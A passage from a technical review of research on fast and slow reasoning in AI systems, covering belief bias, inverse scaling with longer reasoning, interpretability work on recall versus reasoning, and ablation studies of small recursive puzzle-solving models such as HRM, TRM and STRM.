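| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |
| Always "invalid" | 78.0% | 25.6% | +52.4 |

The imaginary model's answers do not depend on whether a conclusion is believable, yet it gets the largest bias score. This happens because half of the arguments use made-up words, and Poddar and colleagues count conclusions such as "some zimons are not glorps" as unbelievable. Their set therefore has 64 invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and only 20 with believable ones. Llama 3.2 3B accepted just 16% of the valid arguments, and its general tendency to reject arguments would by itself produce a difference of about 43 points. Gemma accepted too many arguments,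 which shifts the score in the opposite direction. The large biases in weaker models are therefore doubtful. This doubt does not extend to the near-perfect scores of the best models, because a fixed tendency to accept or reject arguments could not produce them.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of writing out reasoning steps. One version of the prompt told models to think step by step but still asked for a one-word reply, and that instruction made no significant difference. Syllogisms are only one kind of argument, but *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that models show the same bias with other rules of logic.

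### When slower answers are worse

Longer reasoning can make language models less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% when it reasoned at length. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, several models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few examples of students with known grades in the prompt largely fixed this.

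Models that reason at length can still be misled by a question that resembles a familiar puzzle. One question imitates the birthday paradox, the result that it takes surprisingly few people before two probably share a birthday. It describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The models often began their reasoning by comparing the question to the paradox, then applied the complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant material, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

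Gema and colleagues sometimes set the amount of reasoning themselves and sometimes compared the shortest and longest of five answers to the same question. On the fruit question with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the extra length could be a result of the error rather than its cause. On logic-grid puzzles, the longest answers were usually the least accurate, while setting a larger reasoning budget had mixed effects. Claude's drop in accuracy on the fruit question is stronger evidence because it appeared under both methods. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

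Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained models to favour one style of answer. They assembled 2,000 questions based on ten mental shortcuts, such as overconfidence, each with an intuitive answer and a deliberate one. A language model wrote most of the answers from an expert's examples, and the expert revised about a fifth of them. Because models might favour longer answers, the researchers adjusted the two kinds to almost the same average length, 82 and 84 tokens. They then trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to prefer either the intuitive or the deliberate answers, and tested them on ten benchmarks. These are some results for Llama with one of the two training methods:

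| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on fast answers | Trained on slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

Slow training helped with arithmetic and fast training with common sense. When Ziabari and colleagues mixed the two kinds of answer in seven proportions, accuracy changed gradually from one extreme to the other. They conclude that neither style is best for everything. However, fast training raised common-sense scores by less than 1.5 points, and much of the contrast comes from slow training lowering them. With the other training method, Llama's StrategyQA score hardly fell.

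The training also changed the models' style more directly than their computation. In one example, the question is whether someone will ace an interview. The fast answer is a confident yes, while the slow answer recommends preparation, and both use about the same number of tokens. However, the model trained on slow answers wrote more when the researchers asked it for a final answer, so its advantage in arithmetic may come partly from extra steps.

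More reasoning can also change which outside influences affect a model. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents that operate a web browser on a user's behalf. The agents were built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with it set high. Each agent bought groceries in a simulated shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. Some saw a product already selected, and others saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product about half the time.

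| | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | about 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made the models less likely to keep the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, as the researchers had predicted from dual-process theory. The effects varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is about chance. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

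Following the label was less clearly a mistake. The user had given no preferences, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose one carton of milk over another. A preselected box carries less information. The results fit the simpler explanation that reasoning makes an agent rely more on stated reasons. That would be a weakness in a shop with misleading labels, but this experiment included no label that pointed to the worse product.

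### Practice turns slow answers into fast ones

If deliberation is a learned habit, as Leibo and colleagues argue, practice should shorten it. In *CogniDual Framework*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of open models. Each model answered up to 1,000 practice questions twice, once directly and once with a chain of thought. The researchers selected the questions that the model got right only with a chain of thought, had the model shorten those reasoned answers to their conclusions, and trained it on the shortened answers. They then tested its direct answers on 1,000 new questions from the same dataset.

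| Llama 2 13B | Direct, before | Direct, after | With a chain of thought, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 (logic) | 5.3% | 76.2% | 97.9% |
| ReClor (logic) | 59.9% | 77.7% | 89.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9% | 29.0% | 29.1% |

The mathematics scores barely moved because the models tended to write out steps even when told to answer directly, which left almost no gap for practice to close. The large gain on LogiQA calls for caution, partly because the models judged whether their own answers matched the correct ones. The untrained model's score of only 5% also suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the improvement may be in how it answered.

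Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, followed reasoning models through reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and common-sense questions. The written reasoning grew longer as accuracy improved, then shrank while accuracy held steady. After training, the models did about as well with their reasoning turned off as with it on, which is what the learned-habit view predicts.

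Once the model's written reasoning began to get shorter, performance on the kinds of task left out of training fell quickly, and it kept falling as training went on. The written reasoning was also correct and complete less often, even as more of the final answers were right. A model can therefore become fast and accurate on tasks it has practised while becoming less reliable on others, and a test that covers only the practised tasks won't reveal the loss.

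### What answers reveal about mechanism

These experiments show that written steps can change a model's answers. GPT-3's intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29% when it was told to use algebra, and the instruction caused the change because the weights and the problems stayed the same. Since the same weights produced both patterns of answers, the patterns can't be evidence of two reasoners. Lampinen and colleagues make this point against calls for a separate symbolic System 2, because their strong model gave both biased and careful answers on the card task without one. They accept that people may have control mechanisms that language models lack.

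One set of weights may still contain distinct parts, some that mostly retrieve answers and others that carry out steps, and the answers alone wouldn't reveal them. If a system learned with practice to answer without writing out its steps, that wouldn't show whether it had one network or two, because a single network could absorb its own reasoning and a system with two networks could train the fast one on the slow one's answers.

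The drop in accuracy when a model is forbidden to use reasoning steps can also overstate how much the task requires them. A model that has learned to reason before every answer may do badly without steps partly because the situation is unfamiliar. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether recall and reasoning use different mechanisms.

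## Interpretability: do recall and reasoning sit in different parts of one network?

Interpretability researchers examine and alter a network's internal activity to learn how it arrives at its answers. They have found a small group of neurons that performs addition and behaves much like a separate module, but the evidence for a general split between recall and reasoning is much weaker.

### How researchers look inside

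Each transformer layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then processes the result at each position using thousands of simple units called neurons.

One way to study these components is to compare a layer's activity under two conditions, such as a request for a quick answer and a request for careful reasoning. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this indirectly. For each condition, it draws up a table of how similar the layer's responses are to every pair of inputs. It then measures how well the two tables agree:

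CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the responses to inputs i and j in one condition, and Lᵢⱼ is their similarity in the other. Each similarity is the sum, over neurons, of the product of the two responses after subtracting each neuron's average activity. ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in K. CKA is 1 if K and L have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. For a layer with a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between that neuron's activity in the two conditions.

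A comparison like this shows where activity differs, but not whether the difference affects the answer. To test that, researchers have to intervene. They can ablate a component by setting its output to zero and see which abilities suffer. They can also record a component's output on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the answer changes as they predicted, the component carries the information they thought it did.

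Part of a network needs more than distinctive activity to count as a module. It should also be localised, be independent under damage, and have a narrow interface. A pocket calculator in an office clearly has all three properties. It sits in one place. If it breaks, the staff can still write letters, and if the printer breaks, the calculator still works. It exchanges only numbers with its user, so another calculator could replace it. An exact solver outside the network has the same properties by design, and researchers have also built small networks with two modules. It is harder to tell whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

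### Do lower layers recall and higher layers reason?

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 open models multiple-choice questions under two instructions, one to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and the other to think at length. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, reasoning raised average accuracy by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science.

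The overall change is the share of answers that reasoning corrected minus the share it spoiled. When the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, reasoned, it spoiled 53% of its right answers, while the 70-billion version spoiled 7%. Corrections differed much less, with the small model fixing 29% of its wrong answers and the large one 38%. Larger models therefore gained more from reasoning mainly because they spoiled fewer right answers.

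Yang and colleagues then used CKA to compare the two conditions layer by layer in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The lower layers responded similarly under both instructions, but the higher layers responded differently. They conclude that knowledge retrieval happens mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones.

That conclusion goes well beyond the measurement. They compared activity only at the tokens of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, so they measured how an instruction changes the way the model processes a question. Each layer also works on the output of the layer below, so a small initial difference can grow with depth whatever the higher layers do. Comparing two differently worded requests for a quick answer would show how much of the divergence comes from wording alone.

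In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 24 benchmarks through Qwen2.5-7B and measured what share of the numbers in each layer was close to zero at the end of the question. The benchmarks seemed to differ in the lower layers, but their order depended heavily on the prompt's wording. After the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the original. With or without the added word, the lowest four layers showed no significant difference between benchmarks that mainly need knowledge and those that mainly need reasoning (p = 0.21 and 0.19).

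Wang and colleagues also trained probes on three models, using two sets of science questions and two of reasoning questions. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the right option from a layer's activity before the model answers. In Qwen, the best probe beat a baseline of always choosing the most common option by 69 points on SciQ, a set of school science questions, but by only 11 points on MathQA. In the other two models, probes hardly beat that baseline on the reasoning questions. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the prompt templates for the two kinds of question.

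This is a difference between the tasks, but it does not place recall and reasoning in separate layers. The answers to the science questions became readable only in the middle and later layers, which fits poorly with the idea that recall happens in the lower layers, though a model might still retrieve a fact early and match it to an option later. On the reasoning questions, the model may not have worked out the answer yet. Wang and colleagues also looked at activity while Qwen was writing its answers. When it was heading for a wrong answer, its attention varied more between focused and diffuse, in both a low layer and a high layer, on all three benchmarks. They treat all these results as associations, since they did not disable or swap anything in the model.

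### Damaging one ability and sparing the other

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 30 recall prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning prompts. Some of the reasoning prompts were puzzles in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences. The researchers identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded differently to the two kinds of prompt, and then disabled each group.

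| What they disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
| Parts linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

Here each ability could be impaired while the other was almost untouched, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation. This is stronger evidence that the two are separate than damage that impairs only one ability, because that ability might just be the more fragile one.

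The experiment is small, though. With 30 prompts of each kind, a fall of 15% is at most four or five answers. Some of the reasoning prompts may not have needed reasoning. One asks which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, and a model could answer that from memory. The language puzzles also differ from the recall questions in many ways besides needing reasoning, such as including an unfamiliar language. Reasoning fell by only 14%, so the disabled parts can't have been the whole reasoner, unless other parts took over.

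The results also do not support a division by depth; any division between recall and reasoning would lie within layers. The layers that showed a consistent preference for recall are spread from layer 3 to layer 25, and the three with a preference for reasoning are layers 1, 2 and 18, although Fartale and colleagues describe the early layers as mainly for recall and the later ones as mainly for reasoning. Of the 583 attention heads with a consistent pattern, 239 showed a preference for recall, 219 showed a preference for reasoning and 125 were mixed.

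In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire found a boundary in a different place. They split a model's weights into components and ranked them by curvature, or how sharply the model's error rises when a component changes slightly. Components that many inputs share tend to have high curvature. Removing those with low curvature made the model worse at recalling facts, but it could still find facts in a text it had been given and do general logical reasoning.

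Arithmetic got worse along with recall, though most people would count arithmetic as reasoning. The division that Merullo and colleagues found is therefore between narrowly used and widely shared mechanisms, which only partly matches the division between remembering and working something out. One explanation is that a model partly remembers its arithmetic, as people remember their times tables.

### Memorised answers that depend on calculation

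If recall and reasoning used separate machinery, a network that had memorised an answer would not need to calculate it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by training small transformers on data with deliberate mistakes. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples. In 5% of these the sum was wrong, and the network could reproduce those sums only by memorising them.

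By training step 4,000 the network had learned to add well enough to give the correct first digit for nearly all the problems with wrong sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong sums after step 5,000. Even when it had memorised them perfectly, it still worked towards the correct answer before overwriting it at the last layer. The researchers showed this by converting each layer's activity into the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. One layer before the end, this was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer the figures were roughly zero and 100%.

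Another network learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" If Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer is Helen. The network has to identify Drew to answer a new question like this, but it could reproduce a memorised wrong answer without identifying Drew. Du and colleagues erased the information about the middle person from the network's activity. This hurt its answers to new questions most, but also made the memorised answers substantially less likely. The researchers also traced the circuit for each ability, meaning the smallest set of connections that reproduces it. The circuit for memorised answers often contained the circuit for new questions.

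Recall depended on the calculation, but not the reverse. In the addition network, the researchers replaced the activity of the feed-forward neurons with activity from a copy saved before the network had learned the mistakes. This removed much of the memorised material and left addition intact. Interfering with the calculation, however, also damaged recall of the memorised material.

These networks had at most eight layers in the main experiments, and they answered without writing any steps. They memorised exceptions to a rule, so they could build on the rule's calculation. No calculation yields the capital of France, so a large model may well store such facts differently, and the results don't contradict those of Fartale and colleagues. But they do show that a memorised answer needn't come from a separate store, and that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a network couldn't work out the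 right one.

### Two paths to one sum

Large models also mix recall with calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces the feed-forward neurons with 30 million "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning. They followed how these features influenced one another, then checked the main steps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

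When the model adds 36 and 59, two paths run in parallel within a single forward pass. One adds roughly 36 to roughly 60 and estimates a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach, which is not what the tracing showed.

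The model needs both the approximate path and the exact path to get the sum, and neither path is slower or checks the other. This makes them a poor match for System 1 and System 2 respectively. The exact path also relies on memory, because the model has learned the addition table for single digits and looks up the result.

The same study traced how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The model reasoned in two steps within one forward pass, but each step was recall. It also had a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. If inference consists of one recalled fact leading to another, the network may not divide cleanly into a part that recalls and a part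 that reasons for questions like this.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their examples from these successes, so the examples show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### A module for addition

The best candidate for a module so far is in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that this happens because a network has a limited number of weights, so training favours reusing them.

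The model represents each number as a position on several circles at once. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at this angle:

angle = 360° × n / T

On the circle with a period of 10, the number 6 sits at 216° and 8 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same position as 144°, where 4 sits, giving the last digit of 14. Other circles have periods of 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100. A large circle gives the approximate size of the number, because neighbouring numbers are close together on it, and the small circles help pick out the exact one. When the researchers disabled just the two neurons that track odd and even, the model's probability shifted towards neighbouring wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar division of labour, though the details differ.

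The evidence for localisation is strong. Addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward block. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%.

The interface is also narrow. Feucht and colleagues took the internal result of "6+8=" and inserted it into an unrelated question about months, using at most 24 of the 4,096 dimensions of activity at that position. The model tended to answer February, and across such swaps it was about as accurate as it normally is on months. When they instead inserted the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model never named a month and gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high. For month questions the model normally got wrong, the swap still revealed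 a correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, it had reached 30 but failed to convert 30 into June.

It is less certain that one ability can be damaged without harming the others. The ablations show how the model handles sums, months, weekdays and hours without the 28 neurons, but a full test would also have to show that recall and other kinds of reasoning survive. Goodfire also calls the causal account "compelling, but incomplete". To change the model's answers by moving its position on the circles, the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal.

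This module is also not a System 2, because it works within a single forward pass. None of these experiments shows where reasoning in general happens in the network. The evidence that it is independent of recall comes mainly from 60 prompts, and nobody has isolated a narrow interface for it like the one for addition. Most of the experiments also examine a model before it writes anything, so they don't show which parts it uses while writing a chain of thought.

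## Ablation studies: small networks built with a fast and a slow module

Researchers can build a network with a fast and a slow module, then remove or merge the modules to see what each contributed. They have done this most thoroughly with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a very small network, with a slow module guiding a fast one, could beat large language models on difficult puzzles. Other researchers soon found that the network did about as well without its slow module. Later work has brought back the difference in speed, but inside a single network.

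### A fast module inside a slow one

HRM has 27 million weights, while large language models have billions. Its two modules are small transformers with the same design. Each has its own state, a list of numbers for every cell of the puzzle, which it updates again and again. One cycle looks like this, where L is the fast "low-level" module and H is the slow "high-level" one:

fast state ← L(fast state + slow state + puzzle), repeated T times

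slow state ← H(slow state + fast state), once

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old state. After N cycles, HRM converts the slow state into an answer, filling in every cell at once. Wang and colleagues used two cycles with two fast updates in each, so the modules run in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. Each module has four layers, so the six runs apply 24 layers in total.

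When a network keeps feeding its state back into itself, the state tends to stop changing, and further steps then add nothing. This also happens in HRM's fast module, but its state starts changing again when the next slow update changes one of its inputs. Wang and colleagues took the idea of using two speeds from the brain, where some regions work at a slower rhythm than others.

HRM can repeat these cycles in an outer loop. Each round passes through 24 layers and produces a complete answer, and HRM can carry both states into the next round, for up to 16 rounds. This gives it an effective depth of 384 layers, which allows much longer chains of dependent steps than a short fixed stack does. Training corrects HRM after every round, so it learns to improve whatever draft it starts from.

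HRM uses a halting rule to decide when to stop. After each round, it estimates the value of stopping, which is the chance that its current answer is right, and the value of continuing. It stops when stopping has the higher value, or after 16 rounds. During training, it must sometimes complete a random minimum number of rounds first, which encourages longer runs.

Wang and colleagues compare this halting rule to the switch between System 1 and System 2, since an easy puzzle gets few rounds and a hard one gets many. Both modules belong to System 2, the slow process, because both run before every answer and the fast module never gives an answer of its own. Ablating HRM can therefore show whether slow reasoning benefits from having two parts that run at different speeds, but not whether intuition and reasoning need separate networks.

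### The puzzles

François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each task usually shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule, such as turning every enclosed area yellow. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complex rules, though at least two members of the public solved each task.

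Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme themselves. It has 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing, and an answer counts only if the whole grid is right. They measured difficulty by how often a good Sudoku program has to guess and backtrack. It does so an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for another recent collection. Since that program already solves the puzzles, the benchmark is meant to test whether a neural network can learn a solving procedure from examples instead of having it programmed in.

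HRM scored 40.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, 5.0% on those of ARC-AGI-2 and 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same data and answering in a single pass, scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on the other two. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the Sudokus. The comparison with o3-mini is uneven because HRM had trained on each type of puzzle separately and o3-mini had not.

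### The ARC Prize audit

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports an audit of HRM by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. On tasks that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The auditors thought the first score was impressive for such a small model, but they did not consider the second meaningful progress.

They then tested HRM's components, first replacing the two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size and leaving everything else, including the outer loop, unchanged. With no tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, and the two were level when each had only one round. HRM does more computation per round, which may explain part of the gap.

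The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The halting rule changed the score by only a few points compared with always running 16 rounds.

Most of the loop's benefit came from using it in training. The auditors trained one model with up to 16 rounds and another with one, then tested both with a single round, so both did the same amount of computation per answer. The model trained with more rounds scored more than 15 points higher. Training it to correct its answers had apparently improved its first answer.

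The audit also found that HRM is seriously limited because it can't attempt a task it wasn't trained on. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and a label for the task, not the example pairs, so it must have learned in training which rule goes with which label. When the auditors trained it only on the example pairs from the 400 public test tasks, it still scored 31%, down from 41%. Those pairs don't include the test answers, so this isn't cheating. But most of HRM's ability came from hours of training on the tasks in the test, whereas a person can work out the rule when they first see the examples.

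Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module. They gave the fast module eight layers instead of four, to keep the size the same, and had it update one state at every step. On Sudoku this flat version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also found that the released code nearly always runs every round in tests, regardless of the halting rule. Applying the rule in tests did not improve accuracy. In practice, the rule saves time in training but does not control how long HRM spends on a test puzzle.

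Even if HRM doesn't need two modules, they might still divide the work as their names suggest. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this by interfering with each module's state. On Sudoku, the slow state held the growing solution. Freezing it after the first round lowered accuracy by about 9 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. On mazes, inserting the fast state from another maze destroyed roughly half of the valid paths in all but the first few rounds, while inserting the slow state had little effect until the last round. Neither module is inherently a planner or a worker, because training gave them different roles for different puzzles.

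### One network with two states

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, merged the two modules into one. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network, f, with two layers and 5 to 7 million weights on most of the puzzles. It still keeps two states, which play the parts of a draft answer and a set of working notes:

notes ← f(puzzle + draft + notes), repeated 6 times

draft ← f(draft + notes), once

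TRM runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. The puzzle appears only in the first line, and its presence or absence determines which job the network does. Someone solving a Sudoku on paper does something similar, with firm numbers in some cells and small pencilled candidates in others. TRM converts only the draft into an answer. It also has a simpler halting rule, but *Resample the Answer* (2026) notes that the standard test switches this rule off too.

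TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, where HRM had solved 55.0%. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature at a time.

| Version | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and draft | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| Self-attention layers | 74.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

Using two networks instead of one doubled the number of weights and slightly lowered the score, while using one state instead of two lowered it much more. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that a single state has to hold both the current answer and the reasoning, and that without the stored reasoning the network would have no record of how it reached its previous answer.

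The largest effect comes from the training method rather than the fast and slow modules. HRM's training traces the error back through only the last fast update and the last slow one, which is valid if the states have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they had not and traced the error through a whole cycle instead, which accounts for 31 points. Comparing HRM with TRM is therefore weak evidence about their structure unless both are trained the same way.

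The choice of layer also shows how narrow these models are. For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the usual attention heads with fixed connections between cells. The version with fixed connections solved none of the large mazes in the Maze-Hard benchmark, while the version with attention solved 85.3%. The attention version also scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly better than HRM, while using about a quarter as many weights.

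### One state with many speeds

In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, removed the second state as well. Their model, STRM, has a single state and one update rule:

state ← (1 − a) × state + a × f(state + puzzle)

The rule keeps part of the old state and mixes in some of the network's new output. (STRM also rescales the state before each update.) The state has 512 numbers, or channels, for each cell, and each channel has its own rate, a. The rates run from 1 down to 1/49, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A channel with a rate of 1 holds only the latest output. A channel with a rate of 1/49 moves about 2% of the way towards each new output, so after 30 updates more than half of its old value remains:

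(1 − 1/49)³⁰ ≈ 0.54

The network reads every channel at each step, but the answer comes only from the slower half of the channels. A result in a fast channel can therefore affect the answer only if later steps carry it into the slow channels. The fast channels can act as working notes and the slow ones as the draft, although the design does not label them that way.

Glass and colleagues gave STRM and TRM the same number of weights and the same computation, and trained each twice from different random starting points. On Sudoku-Extreme, TRM peaked at 88.3% of puzzles solved but fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while STRM peaked at 92.1% and finished at 91.2%. On six kinds of pencil puzzle, STRM averaged 81.0% over the second half of training and TRM averaged 73.4%. Their best scores on mazes were almost the same.

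Removing parts of STRM shows which of them matter:

| Version | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRM | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Answer comes from all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| One slow rate for all channels | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |

Without averaging, the network solves nearly all of the training puzzles but barely half of the new ones, because it has memorised much of what it saw. Glass and colleagues argue that a slow, delayed route to the answer makes such memorising harder, and that TRM's separate draft had the same effect. On this view, the slow channels restrict what the network can learn and do no planning, whereas Wang and colleagues included a slow part in order to plan.

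Averaging and using many rates rather than one clearly help, since both runs of the full model beat every run of the versions without them. The evidence for reading only the slow channels is weaker because the ranges overlap slightly. The two runs that read all channels scored 83.4% and 90.5%, and the two runs of the full model scored 90.3% and 92.1%.

### Separate networks or separate speeds?

The experiments mostly indicate that two separate networks are unnecessary. The 5-point advantage of TRM's single network is weak evidence by itself, because two TRM runs by Glass and colleagues that differed only in their random starting points ended training 15 points apart. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, comparing shared and separate modules with the same total number of weights. Shared modules did better on mazes and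 ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and a simulation called the Game of Life, and the two performed almost equally on arithmetic. If separate networks had a real advantage, the results should have favoured them more consistently.

It is less clear whether a slow module helps. A single state with no slow part did badly in experiments by Jolicoeur-Martineau and by Glass and colleagues. But the flat version of HRM did as well as the original, and Rodrigues and Kang found that a looped transformer with one state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. These results may differ because HRM was a poor baseline. If its training shortcut was lowering its score by 30 points, a useful slow module might have made little visible difference.

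*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes URM, an ordinary transformer run in a loop, without a slow module, plus a small component that mixes information between neighbouring positions. With one attempt per task, URM scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, against 40.0% and 4.6% for TRM in the same tests. On Sudoku, URM scored 77.6% and TRM 66.8%, but that TRM score is 20 points below the one Jolicoeur-Martineau reported, so the comparison may depend on the set-up. URM shows that a single-speed loop can do very well on ARC-AGI, though adding slow channels might still help.

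Two other models have a stable memory without averaging, and both work better when something in them can't change too quickly. The Simple Recursive Model, from Ge and Liao's *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (2026), has one state but feeds the state from the start of each round into every later step of that round. It matched TRM on Sudoku and did much worse without this input. Because the input changes only once per round, it is also a kind of slow memory, so this result fits with STRM's. Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept two states but limited how far the states could move in one step, and reached 98.4% on Sudoku-Extreme.

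The strongest claim for two speeds comes from language modelling. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, trained models with about 1.2 billion weights to predict the next token of web text. The flat model looped a single block, while the two-speed model had a fast block and a slow block. On average (geometric mean), the flat model gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,000, and the two-speed model about 1 in 65. Five runs of the flat model with various settings all stopped improving at about the same level. But only the two-speed model had gates that controlled how much each update changed the state. The gates alone might explain the difference, given how much controlled updates helped in the puzzle models. When Han gave all models the same training settings, an ordinary four-layer transformer did slightly better than the two-speed model.

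These design choices can matter less than a detail of training. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested a network on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to supply the missing operators, given some numbers and a result. They trained the same network several times, varying only how far back through the loop training traced each error. One version got 99.6% right when the results were in the range it had trained on, but only 17.9% when they were larger. Another got 96.3% and 71.2%. A test limited to the training range would have favoured the first version, although it was much less reliable on larger results.

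### How much the repeated steps add

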